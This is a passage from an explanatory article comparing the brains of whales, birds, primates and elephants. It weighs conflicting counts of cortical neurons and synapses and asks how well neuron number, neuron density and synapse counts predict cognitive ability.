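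The killer whale figure has different weaknesses. Ridgway and colleagues used counts from the 1980s, made on thin slices from only two areas on each side of the brain. They also averaged neuron density across the layers of the cortex as if all were equally thick. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the outermost layer is thick and has very few neurons. If that layer took up a third of the cortex and the others shared the rest equally, the average density would fall from about 16,300 to 13,100 neurons per cubic millimetre. The formula's prediction of 4.8 billion neurons implies a density of only about 1,800, so this correction removes little of the difference.

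### One whale and a scaling rule

For the minke, the lower count is more convincing. It covers the whole cortex of one hemisphere and matches a rule the researchers had already worked out from other species. Ridgway and colleagues accept that the two methods agree in other animals when stereologists take enough samples, and they doubt the high count for the harbour porpoise. The lower minke count comes from a single whale, but Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect individuals of a species to differ by only 20 to 50%.

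Applying the result to dolphins is riskier because minke whales are baleen whales, whose ancestors separated from those of toothed whales, including dolphins, about 30 million years ago. Neuron density also varies among toothed whales. Ridgway and colleagues found a higher density in a killer whale than in a beaked whale with a brain a third as heavy. Poth and colleagues (2005), in *Neuron numbers in sensory cortices of five delphinids*, likewise found fewer neurons in a standard strip of cortex from a pygmy sperm whale than in strips from dolphins. The absolute numbers may be wrong, but these comparisons suggest that dolphins have an unusually high density of neurons in their cortex for whales.

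The case against the high counts is also partly circular. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reject them partly because such counts would make whales extreme exceptions to the scaling rule, but whether whales follow the rule is the question in dispute. The rule already has exceptions on land. Raccoons have twice as many cortical neurons as it predicts, and brown bears have about a quarter as many.

The rule is also imprecise for very large brains. A 1950s study of fin whales reported 6,500 to 7,000 neurons per milligram of grey matter, which Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues accept is within their 95% prediction interval. If grey matter makes up 42% of a fin whale's brain, as it does in the minke, that density implies about 20 billion cortical neurons, while the formula predicts 5.2 billion. A whale could therefore fall within the interval for density and have more cortical neurons than a human.

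The stereologists do not appear to have published a reply. *Astrocyte properties in cetacean cortices* (Venkatesh, McClain and colleagues, 2025), a study of glia with Ridgway as a co-author, came out two months after the minke count. It repeats the 2019 densities without discussing the new count, but the team could have written it before seeing that count. No new count of a whale's cortex seems to have appeared in 2026, and the old ones are still used. Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, cites 37 billion neurons in pilot whales as an established figure and puts whales on the last of four levels of brain organisation, after rodents, other primates and humans.

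A direct test would be to count the neurons in one half of a dolphin's brain by one method and those in the other half by the other method. This may already be possible for the minke whale, because the researchers kept the left half of the same brain to study under the microscope.

### What whales and dolphins can do

Behavioural evidence cannot show which count is right, because most of it comes from captive bottlenose dolphins, and Mortensen and colleagues note that the cognitive abilities of pilot whales are unknown. Bottlenose dolphins can learn to use symbols, interpret images and choose the smaller of two numbers, and some wild ones use tools.

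The neuroscientist Lori Marino and others argue that whales evolved large brains to cope with complex social lives, and some researchers rank whales second only to humans in intelligence. Paul Manger, a co-author of the minke study, disputes this, pointing out that dolphins fail the hardest tests of whether an animal understands that hidden objects still exist.

Mirror tests have not resolved the argument. *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales* (Reiss, 2026) reports tests on four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two used the mirror to examine themselves, and one of those two passed one of several tests that used a mark on her body. The formula gives belugas about 2.7 billion cortical neurons. A cleaner fish has also passed a mirror test, so the beluga result does little to show whether that estimate is too low.

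Manger thinks whales evolved large brains to produce heat. Water draws heat from the body about 90 times as fast as air at the same temperature, and even slight cooling makes many neurons inactive. Des Moines University's *Big cetacean brains generate lots of heat* (2021) reports that whale brains became exceptionally large about 32 million years ago, some 20 million years after whales became fully aquatic. Manger links the change to cooling oceans. In the minke, about 36% of glia in the grey matter and 56% in the white matter contain proteins that may help cells produce heat. If he is right, a whale's large brain is not evidence of intelligence, though it could still support intelligence.

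On the lower count, the minke has about as many cortical neurons as a baboon. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues therefore expect whales to rank between monkeys and great apes in cognitive ability, if whale neurons are as capable as those of primates. An earlier study suggests they may not be. It found that the minke's cortical neurons have shorter dendrites with fewer branches than a giraffe's, so each one may combine fewer signals. Ridgway and colleagues caution that differences in how the brains were preserved could have exaggerated the contrast.

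## The many small neurons of crows and parrots

Crows and parrots have small brains with many neurons, unlike elephants and probably whales, which have large brains with relatively few cortical neurons. Crow and parrot brains weigh only 1 to 25 g, yet the birds do as well as monkeys or apes on many tests. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the isotropic fractionator on 28 bird species, from the zebra finch to the emu. They found that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The advantage over rodents is two- to fourfold, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

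The table compares two parrots with two monkeys that have about as many neurons in the whole brain. The counts and masses come from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence across differing cortical* (2019) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI.

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Brain mass | Neurons per mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g | 150,000 |
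| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g | 106,000 |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g | 182,000 |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g | 96,000 |

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses the 2016 counts to calculate that parrots have 1.6 pallial neurons for every cerebellar neuron, songbirds 0.98 and other birds 0.7. The figure for mammals is 0.26.

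Estimates of the pallium's share of all neurons vary. *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) gives 55% for parrots and 61% for songbirds, compared with about 19% for the cortex of primates. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) gives 62% for parrots and 78% for songbirds. But a bird with 0.98 pallial neurons for each cerebellar neuron must have less than half its neurons in the pallium, so the higher songbird figures probably describe the species with the largest brains.

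Some birds have as many pallial neurons as a medium-sized monkey because their neurons are densely packed and a large share of them are in the pallium. Ravens have 1.2 billion, keas 1.28 billion and blue-and-yellow macaws about 1.9 billion. The macaw has more than a macaque, whose brain is over four times as large. A rook's brain weighs about the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many pallial neurons. Chimpanzees still have far more than any of these birds, with 7.4 billion.

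### Crows, chickens and ostriches

Comparing bird species can separate the number of neurons from their density. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) counted neurons in three members of the crow family (corvids) and in pigeons, chickens and ostriches, with four birds of each species. They cut one half of each brain into thin slices, divided the slices into areas under a microscope and applied the isotropic fractionator to each area.

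They were most interested in two associative areas, the mesopallium and nidopallium, which combine information instead of handling raw sensation or movement. They expected flexible behaviour to depend on the number of neurons in these areas. The table gives figures for one half of the brain.

| Species | Mass of pallium | Neurons per mg | Pallial neurons | Neurons in associative areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
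| Rook | 2.1 g | 197,000 | 409 million | 330 million |
| Carrion crow | 2.1 g | 155,900 | 336 million | 272 million |
| Hooded crow | 2.3 g | 135,300 | 302 million | 238 million |
| Ostrich | 7.5 g | 27,450 | 208 million | 124 million |
| Chicken | 0.43 g | 144,700 | 62 million | 46 million |
| Pigeon | 0.35 g | 117,900 | 40 million | 31 million |

Chickens have about the same density of neurons as crows but only about a fifth as many, and their behaviour is less flexible. This supports neuron number over neuron density as an explanation of intelligence.

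It is less clear that associative neurons matter more than pallial neurons in general. These two areas have about 80% of the pallial neurons in corvids, 78% in pigeons and 74% in chickens, so either count would rank corvids well above both. Only the ostrich, at 60%, helps distinguish the two hypotheses. Only the rook had significantly more pallial neurons than the ostrich, but all three corvids had about twice as many associative neurons as the ostrich.

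But nobody has tested ostriches in the laboratory. The evidence that they are less able than crows is their absence from a collection of 2,608 reports of new behaviour, covering 1,018 bird species. Many zoos and farms keep ostriches, so their absence is some evidence, but it is weak support for a claim that depends on this one species.

Ströckens and colleagues also compared the associative areas with the prefrontal cortex of primates. In one half of the brain, a rhesus monkey has about 68 million prefrontal neurons and a baboon has 115 million. Ströckens and colleagues predict just under 300 million for a chimpanzee. Corvids would then have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have prefrontal neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues accept that this comparison is not entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex.

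### What the birds can do

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) tested whether corvids can hold back an unhelpful movement. Each bird first learned to take food from the middle of an opaque cylinder by putting its head through an open end. The researchers then gave each bird ten trials with a transparent cylinder, a test similar to the transparent box used with elephants. A bird passed a trial if it went straight to an opening, and failed if it first touched the front of the cylinder.

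The five ravens passed every trial. Ten jackdaws averaged 97% and ten New Caledonian crows 92%. In an earlier study, chimpanzees scored 100%, orangutans 99%, bonobos 95% and gorillas 94%. A chimpanzee's brain is about 25 times as large as a raven's, so brain size can't explain these scores. But coyotes also scored 95%, and a test on which so many species score near 100% can't show that ravens and chimpanzees are equally able in general.

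Parrots did much worse on the same test. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor*, predicted that parrots would match corvids and apes, because they have similarly many pallial neurons. Instead, 38 parrots of four species averaged 45%, with species averages between 33% and 59%.

Some of the parrots' touches were not aimed at the food and may have been exploration. Counting only touches aimed at the food as failures raised the average score to 57%. By this measure, great green macaws scored 77%, but African grey parrots only 35%. The parrots also improved over the ten trials, which suggests that inexperience caused some of their mistakes.

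The result is therefore evidence against a simple link between neuron number and ability, unless the cylinder task is a poor test of self-control, in which case the ravens' perfect score is also less impressive.

Other experiments suggest more demanding abilities, such as planning ahead. Güntürkün and colleagues describe ravens that turned down a small immediate reward and chose a tool or token instead, which they used or exchanged the next day to get something better. However, the ravens must already have learned that these objects led to rewards, so they could have valued the objects without thinking about the next day.

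New Caledonian crows can keep track of tools that are out of sight while they work through a sequence of steps. This is more impressive than using a single tool, but these crows already use tools in the wild. *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* notes the criticism that many corvid studies test specialised skills like this one, which may not reflect general ability.

Broader tests address part of this criticism. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika et al., 2020) compared ravens with great apes on tasks developed for primates. According to Güntürkün and colleagues, the ravens did as well as chimpanzees and orangutans except on spatial skills. Carrion crows can also hold about as many items in short-term memory as monkeys can.

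If ravens are as able as chimpanzees, the number of pallial neurons can't fully explain intelligence, since chimpanzees have six times as many. The tests may be too easy to reveal a chimpanzee's advantage, but nobody has shown that either.

Pigeons are also difficult to explain by neuron counts. They have only about one-seventeenth as many pallial neurons as ravens, but the 2017 review by Güntürkün and colleagues found that pigeons matched monkeys on three kinds of test. In one, pigeons and monkeys learned to put pictures of one to four objects in ascending order, and could then order larger numbers they had not seen in training. In another, both learned to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings, and correctly classified new words. On a test of memory for coloured squares, pigeons did slightly better than monkeys.

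The pigeons needed far more training on the number task, and pigeons are generally worse at applying what they have learned to new material. Pigeons and their close relatives also fail some tests altogether. Ring doves, for example, cannot follow an object through a series of hidden movements, although apes, corvids and parrots can. The review concludes that extra neurons make learning faster and more flexible but are often unnecessary for acquiring an ability. This fits the evidence better than a simple ranking by neuron count, and it means that testing only whether animals eventually succeed can miss the advantage of having more neurons.

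### A survey of birds and monkeys

AI Impacts tried to compare general ability by asking people to judge behaviour in the wild. It chose the four species in the first table because they form two pairs, one with about 3 billion neurons per animal and the other with about 1.5 billion. If primate brains were better organised for intelligence, the monkeys should have scored higher than the birds with similar counts.

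The researchers collected published observations of each animal and its close relatives, then wrote short descriptions that hid, where possible, whether the animal was a bird or a monkey. The 83 participants were 77 online workers who had understood the task and a six-person panel that included the study's author. They rated how intelligent the behaviour in each category was and how much each category revealed about intelligence.

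The online workers considered tool use the most informative category. The squirrel monkey and macaw scored almost equally on it, and both outscored the animals with fewer neurons by more than 3.5 points. No other difference between two animals exceeded 1.5 points. The monkeys did slightly better on navigation and shelter, where the owl monkey outscored the macaw despite having half as many neurons. The birds did slightly better on social behaviour, and the animals did not differ significantly on care of young. When AI Impacts weighted the categories by importance, the two animals with more neurons scored highest.

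This is weak support for neuron count, because the overall result depends heavily on tool use. The researchers found no reports of owl monkeys or grey parrots using tools in the wild, and treated this as evidence that neither species does. But grey parrots can use tools in captivity, and scientists have studied both species less than they have studied squirrel monkeys. The participants were not experts on animals, and AI Impacts did not check the method on species whose ranking is better known.

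The survey also matched parrots with monkeys by the number of neurons in the whole brain, not in the pallium. Since a larger share of a parrot's neurons is in the pallium, the parrots probably had more pallial neurons than the monkeys they were paired with. If the number of pallial neurons determines ability, the parrots should have done better than the monkeys, but they showed no consistent advantage.

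### Two claims about density

High density allows birds to fit many neurons into a small head. A rook has about 817 million pallial neurons in 4.2 g of tissue. At the density of human cortical grey matter, about 21,450 neurons per milligram, the same number would need 38 g of tissue, or 8% of the bird's body weight. *Bird brains* suggests that birds evolved small neurons because flight favours a light body. Vanderbilt University also raises the possibility that small neurons came first and mammals later evolved larger ones.

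Herculano-Houzel, quoted by Vanderbilt University, explains that a bird's brain can gain neurons without becoming much less dense because most of its neurons stay small and connect only to nearby cells, while a few grow large enough to reach distant areas. Birds can also sustain so many neurons because a pigeon's neuron uses only about a third as much energy as a mammal's.

The claim that density itself makes animals intelligent is much harder to defend. Ranking animals by density would put mice above humans. Even the ostrich has a slightly higher density than humans, at 27,450 neurons per milligram. A more plausible claim is that density could be useful when other things are equal.

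### Information processing capacity

Dicke and Roth (2016), in *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence*, combine density with other properties in what they call information processing capacity. It has four parts:

- the number of cortical neurons, which limits how many cells can work on a problem
- packing density, another name for neuron density
- the distance between neurons, which a signal has to cross
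- conduction velocity, or how fast a signal travels along an axon

Dicke and Roth argue that this combination fits the intelligence of mammals better than brain size does. Humans come first, followed by great apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Whales and elephants rank much lower because they have a thin cortex, low neuron density and slow axons. They suggest that crows and parrots owe their intelligence to having many small, densely packed neurons.

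Higher density could increase speed by shortening the distance between neurons, since a signal's travel time is distance divided by conduction velocity. If neurons were evenly spaced, the distance between neighbours would be one divided by the cube root of their density. For the samples of temporal cortex described earlier, this distance is about 19 micrometres in the mouse and 34 in the human. A fivefold difference in density therefore changes the distance less than twofold.

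The travel time of signals between distant areas depends more on the size of the whole brain. If a chimpanzee's brain had the same shape as a raven's and 25 times the volume, it would be about 2.9 times as long, and a signal with the same conduction velocity would take 2.9 times as long to cross it. Distant areas of a raven's brain could then exchange more signals in a given time, which might partly make up for having fewer neurons.

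But a chimpanzee could cancel this advantage if its axons carried signals 2.9 times as fast. Thicker axons generally conduct faster, but they take up more space, which reduces neuron density. Birds may also gain speed from their body temperature of 40 to 42°C, compared with 36 to 37°C in mammals such as humans and rats, so if their brains do work faster, density is only one possible reason.

These connections make the combined theory hard to test. Density largely determines the distance between neurons, so those two parts are not independent. A researcher would also have to decide how much weight to give each part, and with few species to compare, many combinations of weights could reproduce the expected ranking. A fair test would fix the weights first and then predict how untested species would perform.

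Two studies of people also do not establish whether packing neurons more densely makes people more intelligent. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* found that people with higher IQ scores tend to have neurons whose signals rise faster, as a theory based on speed would predict. But those neurons also had longer and more complex dendrites, and larger neurons are usually packed less densely. *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter predict differences* used brain scans and found that more intelligent people had sparser dendrites. The findings on dendrites may not conflict, because the studies measured different things in different ways.

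### What else the two kinds of brain share

Even the highest neuron counts in birds are well below a chimpanzee's, so Güntürkün and colleagues looked for other features that clever birds and mammals share. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago. If both groups later evolved the same feature independently, complex cognition may be difficult to achieve without it. The researchers propose four such features.

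The first is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium. The second is an area that works like the prefrontal cortex, which in birds is the nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back of the pallium. Its neurons respond to categories, abstract rules and numbers, including zero. Birds and mammals evolved these areas separately, and the bird area is a cluster of cells without the six layers of most mammalian cortex. Birds do have layers in the parts of the pallium that handle sensation. Güntürkün and colleagues infer that a layered cortex may help process sensation but is unnecessary for complex thought.

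The third feature is a dense supply of dopamine-releasing nerve fibres in the associative areas. These fibres signal when an action succeeds and help the animal select relevant information. The fourth is a pattern of neural activity in working memory, which holds information for immediate use. In both groups, neurons fire while an animal remembers something it can no longer see. Recordings from monkeys and crows show that this activity comes in short bursts, although it looks continuous when researchers average many trials.

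Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative. Birds and mammals are only two groups, so some of the similarities could be coincidental or serve purposes other than complex thought. Pigeons also have a nidopallium caudolaterale with a dense dopamine supply, so these two features can't explain why crows learn faster and more flexibly than pigeons. The number of associative neurons is a better candidate, since crows have about eight to ten times as many. The connections between neurons may also differ, and Güntürkün and colleagues call for comparing them in more and less able species of the same group.

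## Synapse counts from mouse to elephant

An elephant's large cortical neurons could each have many more synapses than a crow's small ones, and learning and memory probably depend on changes in synapses. The number of synapses might therefore be a better guide to cognitive ability than the number of neurons. It might also explain why elephants are so cognitively capable with so few cortical neurons.

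### A nearly constant density

Synapse density varies little between species. Sherwood, Miller and colleagues measured it in 25 primate species whose brains differed about 500-fold in mass (*Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution*, 2020). They sampled the primary visual cortex, where the cortex first processes signals from the eyes, and the inferior temporal cortex, which helps an animal recognise objects. They stained a protein found on the sending side of synapses and counted the stained dots in boxes of 3 × 3 × 1 micrometres.

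Synapse density averaged 256 million per cubic millimetre. The lowest value, 195 million, came from the visual cortex of a spider monkey, and the highest, 362 million, came from human inferior temporal cortex. Density therefore varied only 1.9-fold, and it showed no trend with brain mass. The 95% confidence intervals for the scaling exponent lie between −0.05 and 0.06. Even at those limits, a brain 500 times as heavy would have a synapse density 27% lower or 45% higher.

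Neuron density did fall as brains got heavier, so the number of synapses per neuron rose. The number ranged from 671 in a tarsier, a small nocturnal primate, to 5,081 in humans. Human values were somewhat above the primate trend, but the excess was at most borderline significant. Nearly every species was represented by only one brain, and individuals of one species can differ about as much as these species did. Small differences between species therefore mean little, but a strong trend across all 25 species would probably have been visible.

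Karl, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of Mitochondria and Synapses in the Primary Visual Cortex of Mammals*, found the same constancy over a much wider range of brain sizes. They counted synapses in flat sections of visual cortex from 18 mammals, using an electron microscope, which shows individual synapses. The largest brain, from an African elephant, was 12,000 times as heavy as the smallest, from a mouse. The average was about 707,000 synapses per square millimetre. Counts varied 1.5-fold, again with no trend. The table shows eight of the species, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

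| Species | Brain mass | Synapses per mm² | Neurons per mm² | Synapses per neuron on the section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 870,361 | 53,681 | 16 |
| Two-toed sloth | 36 g | 828,190 | 17,425 | 48 |
| Olive baboon | 174 g | 578,396 | 10,495 | 55 |
| Reindeer | 253 g | 800,545 | 6,635 | 121 |
| Manatee | 350 g | 770,590 | 6,258 | 123 |
| Chimpanzee | 408 g | 800,016 | 11,030 | 73 |
| Human | 1,336 g | 672,542 | 7,258 | 93 |
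| African elephant | 4,835 g | 732,506 | 3,119 | 235 |

The last column understates the number of synapses per cell, because a thin section shows only the objects it cuts through and is more likely to cut through a large object than a small one. The synapses in this study were about 0.34 micrometres long. If a neuron's nucleus is 10 micrometres across, a section is about 30 times as likely to hit the nucleus as any one synapse, so the ratio is about 30 times too low. The error depends on the size of the nuclei, which may differ between species.

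Synapse density explains almost nothing about cognitive ability. Of the 18 species, the mouse has the highest density, the sloth ranks above the chimpanzee, and humans rank tenth. The number of synapses per neuron varies much more, but it mostly follows brain mass, doubling with each tenfold increase. Elephants, manatees and reindeer have more synapses per neuron than humans, and giant anteaters have about as many as chimpanzees.

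Limits on space and energy may keep synapse density constant. In *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, Karbowski (2014) notes that axons and dendrites each fill about a third of the cortex in both mice and cats. Within the grey matter, they are about as thick in large brains as in small ones. A cubic millimetre therefore has room for a similar length of axons and dendrites, and a similar number of synapses. Synapses also use much of the brain's energy. Karl and colleagues found that the density of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, is as constant as synapse density, with about 1.9 mitochondria per synapse.

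### Total synapses follow the volume of grey matter

If two species have the same synapse density, the ratio of their synapse totals is simply the ratio of their grey-matter volumes:

elephant synapses ÷ human synapses = elephant grey matter ÷ human grey matter

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues' figures for neurons and neuron density imply about 1,530 g of cortical grey matter in the elephant and 760 g in humans. A gram of brain tissue takes up about 1,000 cubic millimetres. At the primate average of 256 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the elephant's cortex would have about 390 trillion synapses and the human cortex about 195 trillion. The human cortex would have as many synapses as the elephant's only if its synapse density were twice as high, a bigger difference than Karl and colleagues found between any two of their 18 species.

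The same calculation gives a minke whale about 290 trillion synapses in its roughly 1,130 g of cortical grey matter. This estimate does not depend on which of the conflicting neuron counts is right, but neither study of synapse density included a whale. A rook's pallium weighs 4.2 g and would have only about 1 trillion synapses if birds have the same synapse density as primates.

Total synapse count therefore fails in the same cases as brain mass. It ranks elephants and whales above humans, and crows far below cattle.

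These totals assume that the density in one or two areas holds for the whole cortex. Some evidence supports this. Sherwood and colleagues found similar densities in their two areas, and *A single-synapse resolution survey of PSD95-positive synapses in twenty human brain regions* found that synapses in most areas of the human cortex were similar. The exception was an area involved in vision, which had the highest density. Nobody has shown that the elephant's cortex is equally uniform, and Karl and colleagues sampled only one elephant and one human.

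Estimating the elephant's total from the volume of grey matter is more reliable than multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron, because it needs only that volume and the synapse density. The second method gives the elephant only 0.87 times the human total, which seems to contradict the volume estimate. It uses a cortical neuron count 0.34 times the human one and a figure from flat sections of visual cortex, where the elephant has 2.5 times as many synapses per neuron. But ratios from flat sections are not synapses per cell, and the visual cortex may not be typical. Neuron density is 2.3 times lower in the elephant than in humans in these sections, but 5.9 times lower across the whole cortex.

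### Counts from reconstructed neurons

Researchers can also image a block of cortex slice by slice and trace each neuron through the stack to see which neuron each synapse belongs to. The results do not fit easily with a constant synapse density.

Wildenberg, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *Primate neuronal connections are sparse as compared to mouse*, traced neurons in layer 2/3, near the surface of the primary visual cortex, and found that macaque neurons received about a quarter as many synapses as similar mouse neurons. The final version, from 2021, covered 107 macaque neurons and 81 mouse neurons and found two to five times as many synapses on the mouse neurons, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago, Argonne study finds mouse neurons have two to five times more synapses*. On the flat sections, by contrast, the baboon has 3.4 times as many synapses per neuron as the mouse.

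The researchers suggest that the need to save energy explains their result. They trained artificial neural networks on tasks while penalizing each signal and each connection, and larger networks ended up with sparser connections. The experiment shows that the need to save energy could make the neurons of large brains more sparsely connected, but not that it did so in primates.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each method counts. Sherwood and colleagues divided the number of synapses in a region by the number of neurons in it. Some of those synapses are on the dendrites of neurons in other layers, so the result is not a count for any particular cell. Wildenberg and colleagues counted only synapses on the neurons they traced. Macaque neurons of the type they traced could have few synapses while other macaque neurons have many.

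The measured difference in synapse density between mice and primates also depends on the ages of the animals compared. *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice* (Wildenberg, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports counts of synapses on dendritic spines, the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form. In layer 2/3 of the visual cortex, a 75-day-old macaque had 2.44 per micrometre of dendrite, slightly more than the 2.1 in a 105-day-old mouse. A macaque aged about eight years had 0.86. Mice also lose these synapses as they age.

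But age does not explain the conflict with the results of Karl and colleagues, whose baboon was seven years old. The studies also disagree about neuron density. Wildenberg and colleagues found similar densities in macaques and mice, whereas Karl and colleagues found only a fifth as many neurons per square millimetre in the baboon as in the mouse. Small samples may partly explain this difference. Karl and colleagues counted fewer than 90 neurons per species on average.

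Loomba, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, analysed about 1.6 million synapses in cortex from mice, a macaque and two people. Surgeons had removed the human tissue to reach brain tumours. Pyramidal neurons received about 12,000 synapses each in mice and 15,000 in humans, an increase of only 25%, although the human cortex is three times as thick. A review, *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, also reports that human pyramidal neurons in layer 2/3 have more excitatory synapses than rodent ones.

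A 25% increase in synapses per neuron would be too small to keep synapse density constant. In the temporal cortex samples described earlier, neuron density is 5.4 times lower in humans than in mice, so human synapse density would be about a quarter of the mouse's. The early macaque results imply a similar difference, because macaques had the same neuron density as mice but a quarter as many synapses per neuron.

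Older measurements collected by Karbowski also show a large difference, with about 1,050 million synapses per cubic millimetre in mice and 310 million in humans. But they give rats only 300 million and dolphins 1,100 million. Mice and rats seem unlikely to differ so much, so some of the variation probably comes from differences in method. Karl and colleagues also cite a study of the Etruscan shrew, which has the smallest brain of any living mammal. One area of its cortex had nearly three times the synapse density of two areas of the human cortex.

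Synapse density therefore seems to be roughly constant among primates but may be several times higher in some very small mammals. If so, density would be an even worse guide to cognitive ability, because mice would rank further above humans. A higher density in small mammals would not affect the comparison between elephants and humans. None of these reconstructions included an elephant.

### How many synapses the human cortex has

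The disagreements between methods matter more for the absolute number of human synapses. The table shows five estimates for the human cortex, each calculated from published figures.

| Source of the synapse figure | Calculation | Synapses in the human cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, highest number per neuron | 5,081 × 16 billion neurons | 81 trillion |
| Sherwood and colleagues, average primate density | 256 million per mm³ × 760,000 mm³ | 195 trillion |
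| Loomba and colleagues | 15,000 × 16 billion neurons | 240 trillion |
| Karbowski | 30,000 × 20 billion neurons | 600 trillion |
| Karl and colleagues | 1.9 billion per mm³ × 760,000 mm³ | 1,450 trillion |

The density in the last row is Karl and colleagues' count per area divided by the average length of a synapse, which converts it to a count per volume. Sherwood and colleagues used the same conversion when they checked their results with an electron microscope. They got higher densities with the microscope than from stained dots, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap.

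The highest estimate is 18 times the lowest. The two middle estimates come from independent methods and agree fairly well, so a total of around 200 trillion synapses is reasonable. Still, any estimate of the brain's computing power based on synapse counts has a large uncertainty from the start.

### Why large cortices are sparsely connected

A total also says little about how likely two neurons are to be connected. Karbowski estimates this probability as:

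p = M/N

Here M is the average number of synapses per neuron and N is the number of neurons in the cortex. The formula treats each synapse as a link to a different neuron, so it gives too high a value when pairs of neurons share several synapses.

For the mouse cortex, Karbowski uses 7,000 synapses per neuron and 10 million neurons, which gives a connection probability of about 7 in 10,000. For the human cortex, 30,000 synapses per neuron and 20 billion neurons give about 1.5 in a million, which is nearly 500 times lower. With Loomba and colleagues' figures for synapses per neuron and 16 billion human neurons, the difference would be about 1,300-fold.

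A large cortex could not keep the mouse's connection probability, p. The total number of synapses is M × N, or p × N², so if p stayed the same, doubling the number of neurons would quadruple the number of synapses and, at constant synapse density, the volume of tissue. At the mouse's probability, each of the 20 billion neurons in the human cortex would need 14 million synapses. At Karbowski's average of 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the cortex would take up about 560 litres.

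The probability that two randomly chosen cortical neurons are connected falls faster in primates than in rodents as the cortex expands, because primates gain more neurons. By Karbowski's exponents, a tenfold increase in cortical volume reduces this probability to 55% of its original value in rodents and 17% in primates. It should be relatively high in elephants, which have few neurons for the size of their cortex. At the primate average for synapse density, an elephant's cortical neuron would have about 70,000 synapses and a human's about 12,000, and two neurons would be about 17 times as likely to be connected in the elephant. Connection probability is therefore highest in mice, lower in elephants and lowest in humans, so a higher value does not correspond to greater ability.

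Speed is another reason for sparse connections. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, point out that extra wiring enlarges the brain and moves neurons further apart, which delays signals. They estimate that about 10,000 neurons can all have branches close enough to form synapses with one another while delays stay around a millisecond. If the branches of all 10 billion or so neurons in the human cortex were that close to one another, delays would last seconds.

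The brain can avoid such delays by combining dense local connections with sparse long-distance ones. If each neuron sends only one long axon to a distant group, Wen and Chklovskii's estimate of the delay in the human cortex falls from seconds to about 20 milliseconds. Their method is reliable only to within a factor of about ten, but this drop is much larger.

Areas of the cortex remain connected even though connections between individual neurons are sparse. Karbowski estimates that an average area connects directly with about 30% of the others in mice and 8% in humans. The proportion of other neurons that a single neuron connects with differs much more between the two species. A signal between two areas typically passes through only one other area, whatever the size of the brain.

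### Strength, type and wiring pattern

Two synapses can have very different effects. Within one area of cortex, synapses can differ about 30-fold in size. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* compared connections from pyramidal neurons to one type of interneuron, a neuron that mostly inhibits others nearby. A connected pair had an average of 3.3 points of contact in humans and 2.9 in rats, not a significant difference. But each contact had about 6.2 sites for releasing chemical signals in humans, compared with 1.6 in rats. Counting synapses would make these connections look nearly equal, even though the human ones have about four times as many release sites.

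Karbowski infers that synapses are generally weaker in larger brains, based on evidence that neurons in larger brains fire less often despite having more synapses. The comparison between humans and rats covers only one type of connection and may be an exception.

The type of synapse matters too, because excitatory synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to fire and inhibitory ones make it less likely. Karbowski reports that 80 to 90% of cortical synapses are excitatory across mammals, but species with similar proportions can differ in which cells inhibit which. Loomba and colleagues found that the balance of excitation and inhibition on pyramidal neurons was similar in mice and humans, but that the network of interneurons that connect to other interneurons was about ten times as large in humans. The function of this network is unknown, and the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research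 (2022) noted that none of the main AI methods of the time used such a network.

Brains with the same number of synapses can also be wired differently. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque* reports that nearly all areas of the mouse cortex connect with each other, which suggests that Karbowski's 30% is too low. Primate areas form more separate groups. The primary visual cortex connects with all other areas in mice, but almost only with other visual areas in primates. The review argues that the mouse's wiring helps it combine information from different senses, while the primate's lets areas specialise.

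Local wiring may also differ. In simulations of layers 2 and 3, *Of mice and men* found that human pyramidal neurons formed strongly connected groups. The simulations counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within 2 micrometres of a dendrite, so they show only where synapses could form.

Detailed maps can replace such guesses with observed connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes the MICrONS project's map, which includes more than 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses. The researchers had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse while it watched images, so they could compare how neurons respond with how they connect. A human cortex with 200 trillion synapses would have about 400,000 times as many as this map.

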